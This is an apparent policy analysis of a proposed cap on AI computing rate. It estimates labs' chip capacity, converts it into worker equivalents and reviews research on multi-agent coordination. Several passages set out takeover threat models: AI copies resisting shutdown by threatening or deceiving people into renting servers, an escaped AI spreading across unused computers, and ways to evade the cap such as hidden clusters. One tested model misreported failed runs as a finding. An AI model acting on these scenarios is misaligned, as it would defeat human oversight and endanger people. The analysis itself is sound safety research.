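| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6 |

OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2023 was about 103,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly the size of the cap. Two years later, OpenAI had 17 times as much.

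Inference takes only part of this capacity. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computation about evenly between inference and R&D. Half of its December capacity would be about 870,000 H100 equivalents, or almost nine times the cap. The October 2025 estimate of 480,000 assumed a smaller total and a slightly lower share for inference. Epoch AI gives no breakdown for the other four developers. If they also used half for inference, SpaceXAI's inference capacity would have been three times the cap and Google DeepMind's eight times.

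The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) puts the number sold worldwide through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million, so others had about 70%. The worldwide total was enough for 200 systems at the 10^20 FLOP/s cap.

Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A regulator could therefore monitor most of the world's capacity through five owners, but those owners would need to know how their customers use it.

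### How fast capacity is growing

Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their combined capacity at 2 million H100 equivalents, double the previous quarter's. That is enough for 20 systems at the 10^20 FLOP/s cap. The total computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

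The largest sites are growing faster than that. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold per year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, growing 2.3-fold per year. Each megawatt at the largest sites therefore supports about 1.4 times as much computing capacity as a year earlier.

More efficient chips make a system at the cap harder to detect. It needs about 150 MW with H100s but only 72 MW with Google's TPU v7. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites planned for at least 100 MW, so an operator trying to hide a cluster at or slightly above the cap could already build one below that threshold. Hiding a site as large as Colossus 2 would be much harder.

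How this growth affects the number of systems at the cap depends on what the law counts. Suppose the world starts with enough chips for 200 such systems, and capacity grows for a year at the rates Li found, 2.6-fold for raw computing and 4.6-fold for running agents.

| One year later | Systems at the cap | Agents per system | Agents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on peak capacity | 520 | 1.8 times as many | 4.6 times as many |
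| Cap on achieved operations, starting from 200 systems | 920 | unchanged | 4.6 times as many |

Neither version slows the total, because better use of the chips raises either the output of each system or the number of systems. (The same chips would support fewer than 200 systems under a peak cap if operators kept some for training, but the growth rates would be similar.)

Planned sites would exceed the cap by even more. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028, or 37 times the cap. Such projections are uncertain. In October, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the Cedar Rapids site's planned size from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

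### Who would have to split or shrink a system

All five developers have enough chips to run a system over the cap, but they might not be running one, because a data center may hold many separate systems, depending on how the law defines a system. If the three users of Colossus 2 shared it equally, each would have about 490,000 H100 equivalents, still almost five times the cap.

Counting by site can also miss a large system. Google's data centers in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are in the same metropolitan area, but Epoch AI counts them as three sites. In June they had about 140,000, 80,000 and 160,000 H100 equivalents, respectively. Papillion by itself was below the cap, but the three together had almost four times the cap. If Google linked them to run one group of cooperating agents, a rule applied to each site separately would miss most of the group's size.

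A chatbot operator could comply with the limit fairly easily. OpenAI could divide 870,000 H100 equivalents into nine groups, each running copies of the model that never read the other groups' outputs. Most users would notice little difference, because their conversations are separate anyway. Agents working together on one research project would lose more, because those in different groups couldn't build on one another's results. The developer would have to fit the project onto 100,000 H100 equivalents or split it among isolated groups.

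If the cap counted achieved operations, the number of sites over it would fall from about 30 to between two and nine, depending on utilization. At 10% utilization, a site needs a million H100 equivalents to perform 10^20 useful operations per second. Only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene are that large, and Abilene is only barely so. At 24%, the utilization implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, a site would need about 420,000, and seven to nine sites would exceed the cap.

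The rate cap also seems to allow a site that only trains models, because training does not count toward the rate. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would apply instead. If Colossus 2 achieved 40% of its peak during training, it would reach that limit in about 20 days. A model that trains by trial and error produces many outputs as it learns, and a regulator would have to decide whether the rate cap applies to them.

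Aguirre's liability threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100 equivalents, would affect much smaller operators. According to Globaia, SpaceXAI has a cluster of 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s in part of an Atlanta data center. The cluster uses only 17 MW, but as a single system it would be too large to be exempt from strict liability.

The cap limits the size of each system but not the number of systems. At the middle estimate, a system at the cap does the work of 360,000 people, and the chips sold through 2025 could do the work of 72 million people at any moment without any system exceeding the cap. A company that reached the limit could buy another 100,000 H100 equivalents and start a second system. To limit the world total, governments would also have to restrict how many chips companies make or how many each owner may run. A limit per owner would be easier to enforce because there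 are few large owners, but it would restrict cloud companies that rent chips to thousands of unrelated customers.

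## Human organizations as a yardstick for dangerous scale

On the middle estimate, an AI system running at 10^20 FLOP/s could do as much work as 1.5 million full-time employees, about twelve times the workforce of the Manhattan Project at its peak. One argument for a cap is that if a group of people built an atomic bomb or a nerve gas, the same number of capable AI workers might do something as dangerous, so a safe cap would keep the AI workforce smaller than that group.

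The figure of 1.5 million employees comes from multiplying the middle estimate, 360,000 people's worth of work, by 4.2 to convert it to forty-hour weeks. The same conversion turns the likely range of 40,000 to 3 million into 170,000 to 13 million employees.

### What the size of a group can show

If twelve people carried out an attack, twelve were enough with their skills, money and equipment. That doesn't show that eleven would have failed or that another twelve would succeed. Many organizations with more than 10,000 people, such as large grocery chains, aren't dangerous. A regulator therefore learns most from the smallest group that has caused a given kind of harm, and should expect that a more skilled group could do it with fewer people.

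Most headcounts also include people whose work an AI system can't do by itself. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the project's peak at about 130,000 people. Statista gives almost the same number for June 1944, with the vast majority in construction and only a small share in research and development. If that share was a tenth, 13,000 people did the research, and a system at the cap would be equivalent to more than 100 times as many workers. But the researchers couldn't have made a bomb without the plants that the others built and ran. An AI system would have to hire people for that work, trick them into it, or control machines that could do it.

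Far more people work on a project over its lifetime than at its peak. Well over 600,000 people worked on the atomic bomb at some point, according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*, because workers kept leaving and the project kept hiring. That total exaggerates the labor, since many stayed only briefly.

Person-years are a better unit to compare with a rate cap. The project lasted from 1941 to 1946, so even if it had stayed at its peak size throughout, it would have used only 650,000 person-years. A system at the cap supplies that much work in five months on the middle estimate, and in just under four years at the low end of the range. Under a cap a hundred times lower, the middle figure would be about 43 years. A rate cap can slow a large project, which matters a great deal in a war or a race, but a patient operator could still finish it.

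### From one person to the world's workforce

In the smallest case, the 2001 anthrax attack, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that investigators concluded a single US bioweapons researcher had done it with a sample stolen from his own laboratory.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the most extensive biological weapons program known outside government. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995, up from 4,000 in 1989. Roughly a dozen people close to the leader personally carried out the killings and the chemical and biological attacks.

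Two of the larger figures come from Epoch AI, which counts about 10,000 employees at the frontier AI companies combined and gives 2.1 million for the world's largest employer.

| Group | People | Share doing mental work | AI employees at the cap per person, middle | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of the 2001 anthrax letters | 1 | all | 1.5 million | 170,000–13 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle | about 12 | all, along with physical work | 130,000 | 14,000–1 million |
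| Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, 1995 | 10,000 | a few specialists | 150 | 17–1,300 |
| Frontier AI companies, 2025 | about 10,000 | most, though not all in research | 150 | 17–1,300 |
| Manhattan Project | 130,000 at peak, over 600,000 in total | small | 12 | 1.3–100 |
| World's largest employer | 2.1 million | mixed | 0.7 | 0.08–6 |
| US full-time workers, 2024 | 135 million | mixed | 0.01 | 0.001–0.1 |
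| World's working-age population | 5 billion | mixed | 0.0003 | 0.00003–0.003 |

A system at the cap has far more workers than any terrorist group and far fewer than a national economy, whichever end of the conversion range is right. The uncertainty matters most in comparisons with organizations of a few hundred thousand to several million people, because the system's workforce could be smaller or larger than theirs.

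The ratios assume that the AI workers can do the work and that large numbers of them cooperate about as well as people do, which is doubtful. They also treat every worker as average, although a few gifted people can matter more than many average ones.

### Attacks that need few people

Aum Shinrikyo's size and money did little to help its biological program. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and ordinary members staffed the production plants, probably often without knowing what they were making. The head of the program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Yet Bleek finds no sign that the biological attacks harmed anyone, including cult members who inhaled the material by accident. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and would have struggled with most of the later steps if it had. It lacked tacit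 knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory. In 2001, a single person with the right training and access carried out a biological attack that did harm people.

More workers of the same kind would probably not have helped the cult, but one good adviser might have. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* on this possibility. He observes that the people able to release a plague usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, so they rarely want to. An AI that patiently guides an untrained person through each step would give the ability to people who do have the motive. Each of them would need only one AI worker. On the middle estimate, a system at the cap could hold about 2.4 million conversations at once at the pace of human thought.

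Amodei takes the objection that few people would use such help most seriously. Most would-be mass killers are unstable, and a project that takes months may demand more patience than they have. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he calls the lack of motivated attackers flimsy protection, since some terrorists have been patient and one success could kill millions. The small number of past cases is consistent with both views. People with both the skill and the motive have been rare, but all these cases come from a time when AI couldn't supply the skill.

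Computer attacks provide more direct evidence, because researchers can let an AI try one in a simulation. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure it.

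| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools without human help. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

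The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A single agent also has limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware but none of the "Elite" ones. Even so, breaking into a hardened network is ordinarily work for skilled professionals, and one agent did it for less than a programmer earns in a day.

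Each attempt cost $10 to $11 an hour, about the price of renting one H100 from Amazon. One H100 is a hundred-thousandth of the proposed cap. Price is only a rough guide to the hardware used, but a tenfold error would hardly change the comparison.

Someone who wanted to run Kimi K3 privately would need more than eight H200s, because the whole model has to fit in memory. Sixteen H200s have a peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is about 1/6,000 of the cap. A cap low enough to rule out such a machine would also rule out ordinary chatbots.

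Such an attacker also might not need a company's permission, because anyone can download open-weight models. AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in 2025, and that the gap was narrower in later tests. It cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps in cyber capability as quickly.

A cap limits how many attacks one system can run at once. If each attempt occupies one H100 equivalent, a system at the cap could attack 100,000 networks simultaneously, and making one attempt on every network would cost about $17 million in total. Lowering the cap a hundredfold would reduce the number of simultaneous attacks to 1,000. That would slow a campaign against a whole country and give defenders time to repair the weaknesses it exploits, but it would not protect the first 1,000 targets.

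Limits on what each AI worker will do are better suited to this danger. Amodei describes filters that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. A cap on all achieved operations would include the filters' computation, so an operator could gain up to 5% more workers by switching the filters off. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by exempting safety filters from the cap.

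### Speeding up AI research

AI research employs few people. Epoch AI counts 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers, though a broader count of everyone who has contributed to recent progress might reach tens of thousands. A system at the cap would be equivalent to 150 human-speed workers for each of those 10,000 employees on the middle estimate, and 17 at the low end of the range. If there were 50,000 researchers, the ratio would be 30 to one, or three to one at the low end.

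To keep AI workers from outnumbering the 10,000 employees, a cap would have to limit AI to 2,400 people's worth of work at any moment. If AI can do all of AI research, the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is therefore much too high to prevent it from taking over most of that research. OpenAI's researchers still do most of their own high-level planning, so people still set the pace for now. More researchers also need more computing power for their experiments, and AI workers would compete with those experiments for chips.

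The number of AI workers also grows much faster than the number of human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount of AI work that each unit of computing power supports grows about tenfold. Together, these mean that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

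Suppose AI and people each contribute one unit of research effort this year. A year later, people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown from 2 to about 26. If a law had held AI's computing power constant, AI would contribute 10 units and the total would be about 11, because the cap would prevent the 2.5-fold growth from added computing power but not the tenfold growth from the other source.

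A limit on training would do more to slow the tenfold gain, which is the larger source of growth. That gain comes partly from larger training runs, which produce models that need less computation for the same performance. The physical computation used in training has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have added a factor of about three. If the law capped the size of training runs, as Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP eventually would, only the factor of three would remain, and total research effort would double in the year, from 2 to about 4. Research effort would still be growing far faster than human research ever has, and AI researchers might find better algorithms more quickly than people do.

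These growth rates are rough. The tenfold figure rests partly on falling prices, and companies also cut prices when hardware gets cheaper or competition increases. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that all progress goes into running more copies of equally capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. A developer might therefore gain more by making each AI researcher better, which a limit based on headcount would miss.

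A cap could slow AI research if lawmakers set it low enough to allow only a few thousand workers. This would have a serious drawback, because the same cap would apply to systems that do harmless work unless the law treated AI research separately. A company could also weaken the limit by dividing its researchers into isolated groups, since each group at 10^20 FLOP/s could be 150 times the size of today's workforce.

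### Economic and political takeover

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that human-level AI could overpower humanity through sheer numbers. He supposes that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He doesn't assume that the systems are smarter than people, and he leaves open why they would attack.

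His calculation starts from the computation it takes to create the first such AI. He assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy. The developer can use the same amount of computation to run copies afterwards:

10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares them with Intel or Google, which have less than a thousandth as many employees, and with the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many people, including reserves. The copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, until there were billions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said machines of human-level intelligence could in a sense become a majority of the world's population, or at least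 do most of the world's thinking.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems would have ways to prevent people from switching off their computers, which is the obvious objection to his argument. They could persuade or threaten people to rent servers for them, or make a company believe that its servers were doing ordinary work. They could also wait, as rebels often do, until they had a good chance of winning. He acknowledges that these steps are speculative, and each one gives people a chance to notice. His argument is strongest in a world that already depends on AI for much of its work, where switching it all off would be very disruptive.

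At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, a system at the cap could run a million copies if the law counts achieved operations, equal to 0.02% of the world's working-age population. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or more than 300 systems at the cap. His training run would also use a thousand times Aguirre's limit on total computation.

But Karnofsky's threat doesn't require a single system, since the copies could belong to many companies and coordinate by email. Aguirre's definition would treat copies that exchange messages as one system, so their cooperation would break the law, but a regulator would have to discover it before acting. On the middle estimate, the chips sold through 2025 could do the work of 72 million people at any moment, about a quarter of Karnofsky's population, even if every system stayed within the cap.

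Restricting AI to a small number of copies might not be safe either. If most of the world's computers ran no human-level AI, an AI that escaped its developer's control could break into or rent servers and multiply with little competition. Karnofsky cites Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A cap that binds only law-abiding operators would leave those computers open to an escaped AI. To prevent this, the chips themselves would have to enforce the cap, for example by needing permission to keep computing, as Aguirre proposes for large clusters.

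Amodei puts more weight on quality. He imagines millions of instances of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer as well as any person and works on its own for weeks. Each instance would think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how a national security adviser would assess the appearance, somewhere in the world, of 50 million such people who think ten times as fast as everyone else.

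Amodei thinks this country of geniuses could probably take over the world if it chose to. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power as too theoretical, but training sometimes produces strange and destructive behavior that developers don't expect. He also worries that a dictator or a company could use the country to dominate everyone else, and that even a peaceful one could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.

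Fifty million people thinking at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million at human speed. A system at the cap supports about 2.4 million human-speed thinkers on the middle estimate, if each thinks 8.4 tokens per second. (Counting thinkers suits this example because geniuses presumably don't need extra tokens to match an ordinary worker.) The whole country would need about 200 systems at the cap, roughly the number that the chips sold through 2025 could supply if they all ran such a model. A single system would be more like a city of geniuses, which is far smaller, but it's hard to feel safe about a hostile city of 2.4 million people who are all more capable than any living scientist.

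Political repression may need fewer workers than conquest. Amodei notes that autocracies today depend on people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI would remove this check. Suppose one full-time analyst can keep track of what 100 people write and say. A government watching 100 million people would need a million analysts, and one system at the cap could do their work. Lowering the cap tenfold would help little, because the government could give each of ten regions its own system and have officials combine the results.

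Economic disruption depends on the total supply of AI labor, so the size of any one system hardly matters. Epoch AI notes that even the 7 million digital workers it estimated for OpenAI would be too few to cause explosive economic growth, because the world's working population is hundreds of times larger. One system at the cap would equal about 1% of American full-time workers. About 90 such systems, each serving separate customers, could do as much work as all those workers, if the AI could do their jobs.

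Of the three dangers, takeover by sheer numbers is the best fit for a headcount limit, because such a takeover depends on having millions of workers. A cap on each system makes it harder to assemble one huge workforce under a single plan, but an owner with several systems could use people to connect them.

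## Whether many AI copies add up to an organization

The comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the AI companies depend on the assumption that N worker equivalents accomplish what N people accomplish together. The token measurements behind the headcount can't confirm this, because most of them come from single agents working on separate tasks. In a project with thousands of workers, the tasks depend on one another, so somebody has to divide the work, pass on the results and notice when two groups are solving the same problem.

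### Diminishing returns to headcount

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who know the project have to stop and train the newcomers, and a larger group spends more time communicating. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and about 500 billion for a million. Communicating through managers can eliminate most of these conversations, but information gets lost along the way. Brooks also pointed out that some steps have to follow one another, however many people are available.

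Growth economists have a formula for a related problem, which is that researchers often duplicate one another's work. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones let research output grow more slowly than the number of researchers:

output ∝ N^λ

If the number of discoveries is proportional to N^λ, N is the number of researchers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. When λ is 0.5, making twice as many discoveries takes four times as many researchers. One million researchers are 100 times as many as 10,000, but they then make only ten times as many discoveries, because 100^0.5 is 10.

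The last column of the table applies the formula to 1.5 million AI employees, the middle estimate of how many a system at the cap could supply, compared with the roughly 10,000 people at the frontier AI companies.

| λ | 1 million workers compared with 10,000 | 1.5 million workers compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times the output | 150 times the output |
| 0.75 | 32 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
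| 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Economists find λ hard to measure because discoveries have no natural unit and may get harder to make over time.

Large groups of people also have diminishing returns, so N AI workers can still equal N people if returns diminish at the same rate for both. Suppose one AI worker produces as much as one person, and the exponent λ is 0.5 for people. The 1.5 million AI employees then produce only as much as 87,000 people if λ is 0.4 for AI, but as much as 26 million if it is 0.6. A difference of 0.1 in λ changes the result by a factor of 17, about as much as all the uncertainty in tokens per hour of work.

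### One agent against a small team

A team of agents can look better than a single agent just because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving single agents and teams of up to four agents the same tools and instructions, and matching the total number of steps. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task set and team design.

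In one design, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without checking them. In another, they debated until they agreed. In a third, an agent called the orchestrator divided the work and combined the results. In the fourth, which also had an orchestrator, the workers could message each other directly. The last two columns show the relative change in average success rate from the single agent to the best and worst designs.

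| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could study the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, involve making objects in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

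Across all the tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. This average is a poor guide to any particular job, because it depends on which tasks the researchers picked. The researchers also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, teams will be less useful for today's tasks as models improve, though people will presumably give the models harder tasks.

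Coordination also uses tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. The lower figure is for teams whose agents worked alone, and the higher one is for teams with both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. If the whole workforce at the cap had this overhead, the middle estimate of 360,000 people's worth of work would fall to between 58,000 and 230,000. Larger teams could have a higher overhead, or a lower one if most of their members rarely need to communicate.

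Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled token use more directly. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, excluding prompts and final answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person, then that person's employer, then the employer's city. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

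The results were mixed. With 500 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 38% of one set of questions correctly alone and 30% to 33% in teams. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60% of another set correctly alone and 66% in two of the team designs. Tran and Kiela warn that Google's service doesn't reliably control Gemini's thinking budget, which can make teams look better than they are.

They also have a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has read and thought, and M the messages that a team would pass along. If the team computes M from C, then

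I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes, so in theory an agent that has all the material can do at least as well as one that has only the summary.

This holds only if the agent makes good use of all the material it is given, and current models often miss relevant details in long texts. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when that happens. The argument also requires that one agent can hold all the material at once, which is impossible for a project with millions of lines of code or thousands of experiments. For work of that size, the realistic alternative to a team is one agent that repeatedly forgets or rereads material.

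### Large projects

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, though it uses some parts of GCC, an existing compiler.

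The agents had no manager. Each one claimed a task by placing a text file in a shared folder, and if a second agent tried to claim the same task, the software made it choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so 16 agents were no better at it than one, because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

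Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC to compile a random selection of the Linux files and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the bug was in the files that the agents' compiler had compiled, and each agent could look for a different bug. A person came up with this solution, and it required a finished compiler as a reference. A team building something new may not have a reference.

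The agents wrote 140 million tokens. At the middle value of 200,000 tokens per hour of human work, that is 700 hours, or about four months for one full-time programmer. Few programmers could write a working 100,000-line compiler that fast, so the team seems to have done better than the conversion predicts. But it had excellent tests, and Carlini rates the code well below an expert's. He didn't test one agent working alone on the same project, so we can't tell how much of the success came from teamwork.

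The software company Cursor ran much larger teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes its first design, which gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. Agents held on to the file for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got as much done as two or three normally would, which is a λ of 0.23 to 0.37 in the formula. Letting agents edit the file more freely ended the waiting, but they then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

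Cursor solved most of these problems by dividing the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them without talking to one another. Hundreds of agents then worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. A third role, for checking quality and resolving conflicts, slowed the work down, so Cursor dropped it. The first design's poor λ was therefore mostly due to how the agents were organized, and reorganizing them fixed much of the problem within weeks. Lin still considers the system far from optimal.

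Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens, on the order of a million per line of the browser. Carlini's used about 21,000 per line, including the tokens they read. Cursor's larger team used at least several dozen times as many tokens per line, which is consistent with strongly diminishing returns. But the projects also differed in difficulty, models and tools, and Cursor's agents may have rewritten much of their code.

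### Shared errors and weak judgment

In a human organization, a second opinion is useful partly because the second person makes different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same ones. If N copies each estimate some quantity and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

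N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine independent advisers, and a million are worth ten. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two. This limit applies when copies judge the same question but not when they divide up separate tasks, so a thousand copies can still translate a thousand documents.

Even different models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Copies of one model would presumably agree more often, although an operator can vary their instructions or mix models from several companies.

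In one team design that Tran and Kiela tested, several copies answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. With 500 thinking tokens in total, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 38% of one set of questions correctly this way and 49% as a single agent. The team may have scored lower partly because its copies made the same errors, but each copy also had only a fraction of the tokens, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

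Groups of copies also need good judgment about which problems to work on and which results to believe. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test of models on its own work, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, in which none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

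That preference could do a lot of damage in an organization made up of copies. A human manager might have rejected the experiment with the low token limit, but a manager that shares the worker's preference could approve it and send a hundred other agents to follow up. Adding more copies as reviewers wouldn't help, since they would share the preference too. However, the tests cover only a few kinds of office work, and the weakness in judgment may not last long, since Fable 5.2's score is well above the 65% that the best models reached in October.

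Weak judgment matters less where a computer can check the results. An agent doesn't need good taste to see that a program fails its tests or that a proof contains an invalid step. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that checking helps within teams. By their measure, mistakes multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked alone and about four-fold when an orchestrator reviewed the work. But these figures measure the extra work caused by mistakes, and they didn't predict success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams.

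### Advantages of copies over people

Aguirre expects superintelligent systems to form groups that are larger and much more effective than any group of people. Several reasons for this already apply to current models.

Copies need no hiring and very little training. A company that wants 1,000 more experts in some area may need years to find and train them, while an operator with spare chips can start 1,000 copies in minutes. This weakens but doesn't remove one of Brooks's main reasons for expecting large projects to slow down, because a new copy has the skills but doesn't know the project. Carlini's agents started each of nearly 2,000 sessions with no context and spent significant time getting oriented. He had them keep detailed notes for their successors.

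Once a developer has trained a model to do something new, every copy can do it, whereas a company has to teach each employee. But current models mostly don't learn from their work between updates, so what one copy discovers reaches the others only if that copy writes it down and the others read it.

Copies also work without rest, but the figure of 1.5 million employees already includes this.

A more important advantage is that every copy can be as good as the best one. Human organizations have only a few outstanding people and can't assign them to everything. If output is proportional to each worker's productivity times N^λ, where N is the number of workers and λ is 0.5, making every worker ten times as productive achieves as much as hiring 100 times as many. For now, identical copies are a disadvantage in the tasks where Epoch AI found AI lacking, because they all share the same weaknesses.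 An operator can use different models for different roles, as Cursor did when it found that some models planned better than others.

Copies can also exchange information much faster than people. Suppose each member of a 1,000-member organization writes a 500-word note every day, and everyone reads all the notes. At 300 words per minute, a person would need 28 hours a day to read them. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, reading the notes, which come to about 670,000 tokens, costs as much as writing 130,000 tokens, or 40 minutes of work at 200,000 tokens per hour. If the copies share a cache, so that the model processes the notes only once, reading them costs as much as about two minutes of work for each additional copy.

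An AI organization could therefore keep 1,000 members fully informed, which no human organization can do. It couldn't do this with a million members, because the notes would be 1,000 times as long and wouldn't fit in any current model's context. Keeping the notes in context also takes more computation than reading them. In a model with Kimi K2.6's dimensions, a context of 670,000 tokens multiplies the arithmetic for each new token by about 20, so the copies would do better to read the notes, write a summary and continue with only the summary. The summary would lose information, as summaries in human organizations do.

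The operator can avoid some coordination altogether by running fewer, faster copies on the same chips, though at some cost in total output.

### What this does to the headcount comparison

Judging by the experiments, the headcount is too high for work with closely linked steps and about right, or too low, for work that splits into separate parts. Many of the dangers that worry people involve the second kind of work. Agents hardly need to communicate if each one attacks a different computer network or reads the messages of 100 citizens. For these uses, a million worker equivalents may well do what a million people could.

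Designing a new weapon or a better AI model is less divisible. For such projects, 1.5 million employees is probably too high an estimate for current models, given the tokens they spend on coordination and the judgment they lack. A cap also protects less here than it seems to, because cutting the number of workers reduces output less than proportionally. If λ is 0.5, a cap 100 times lower would still allow a tenth of the research output.

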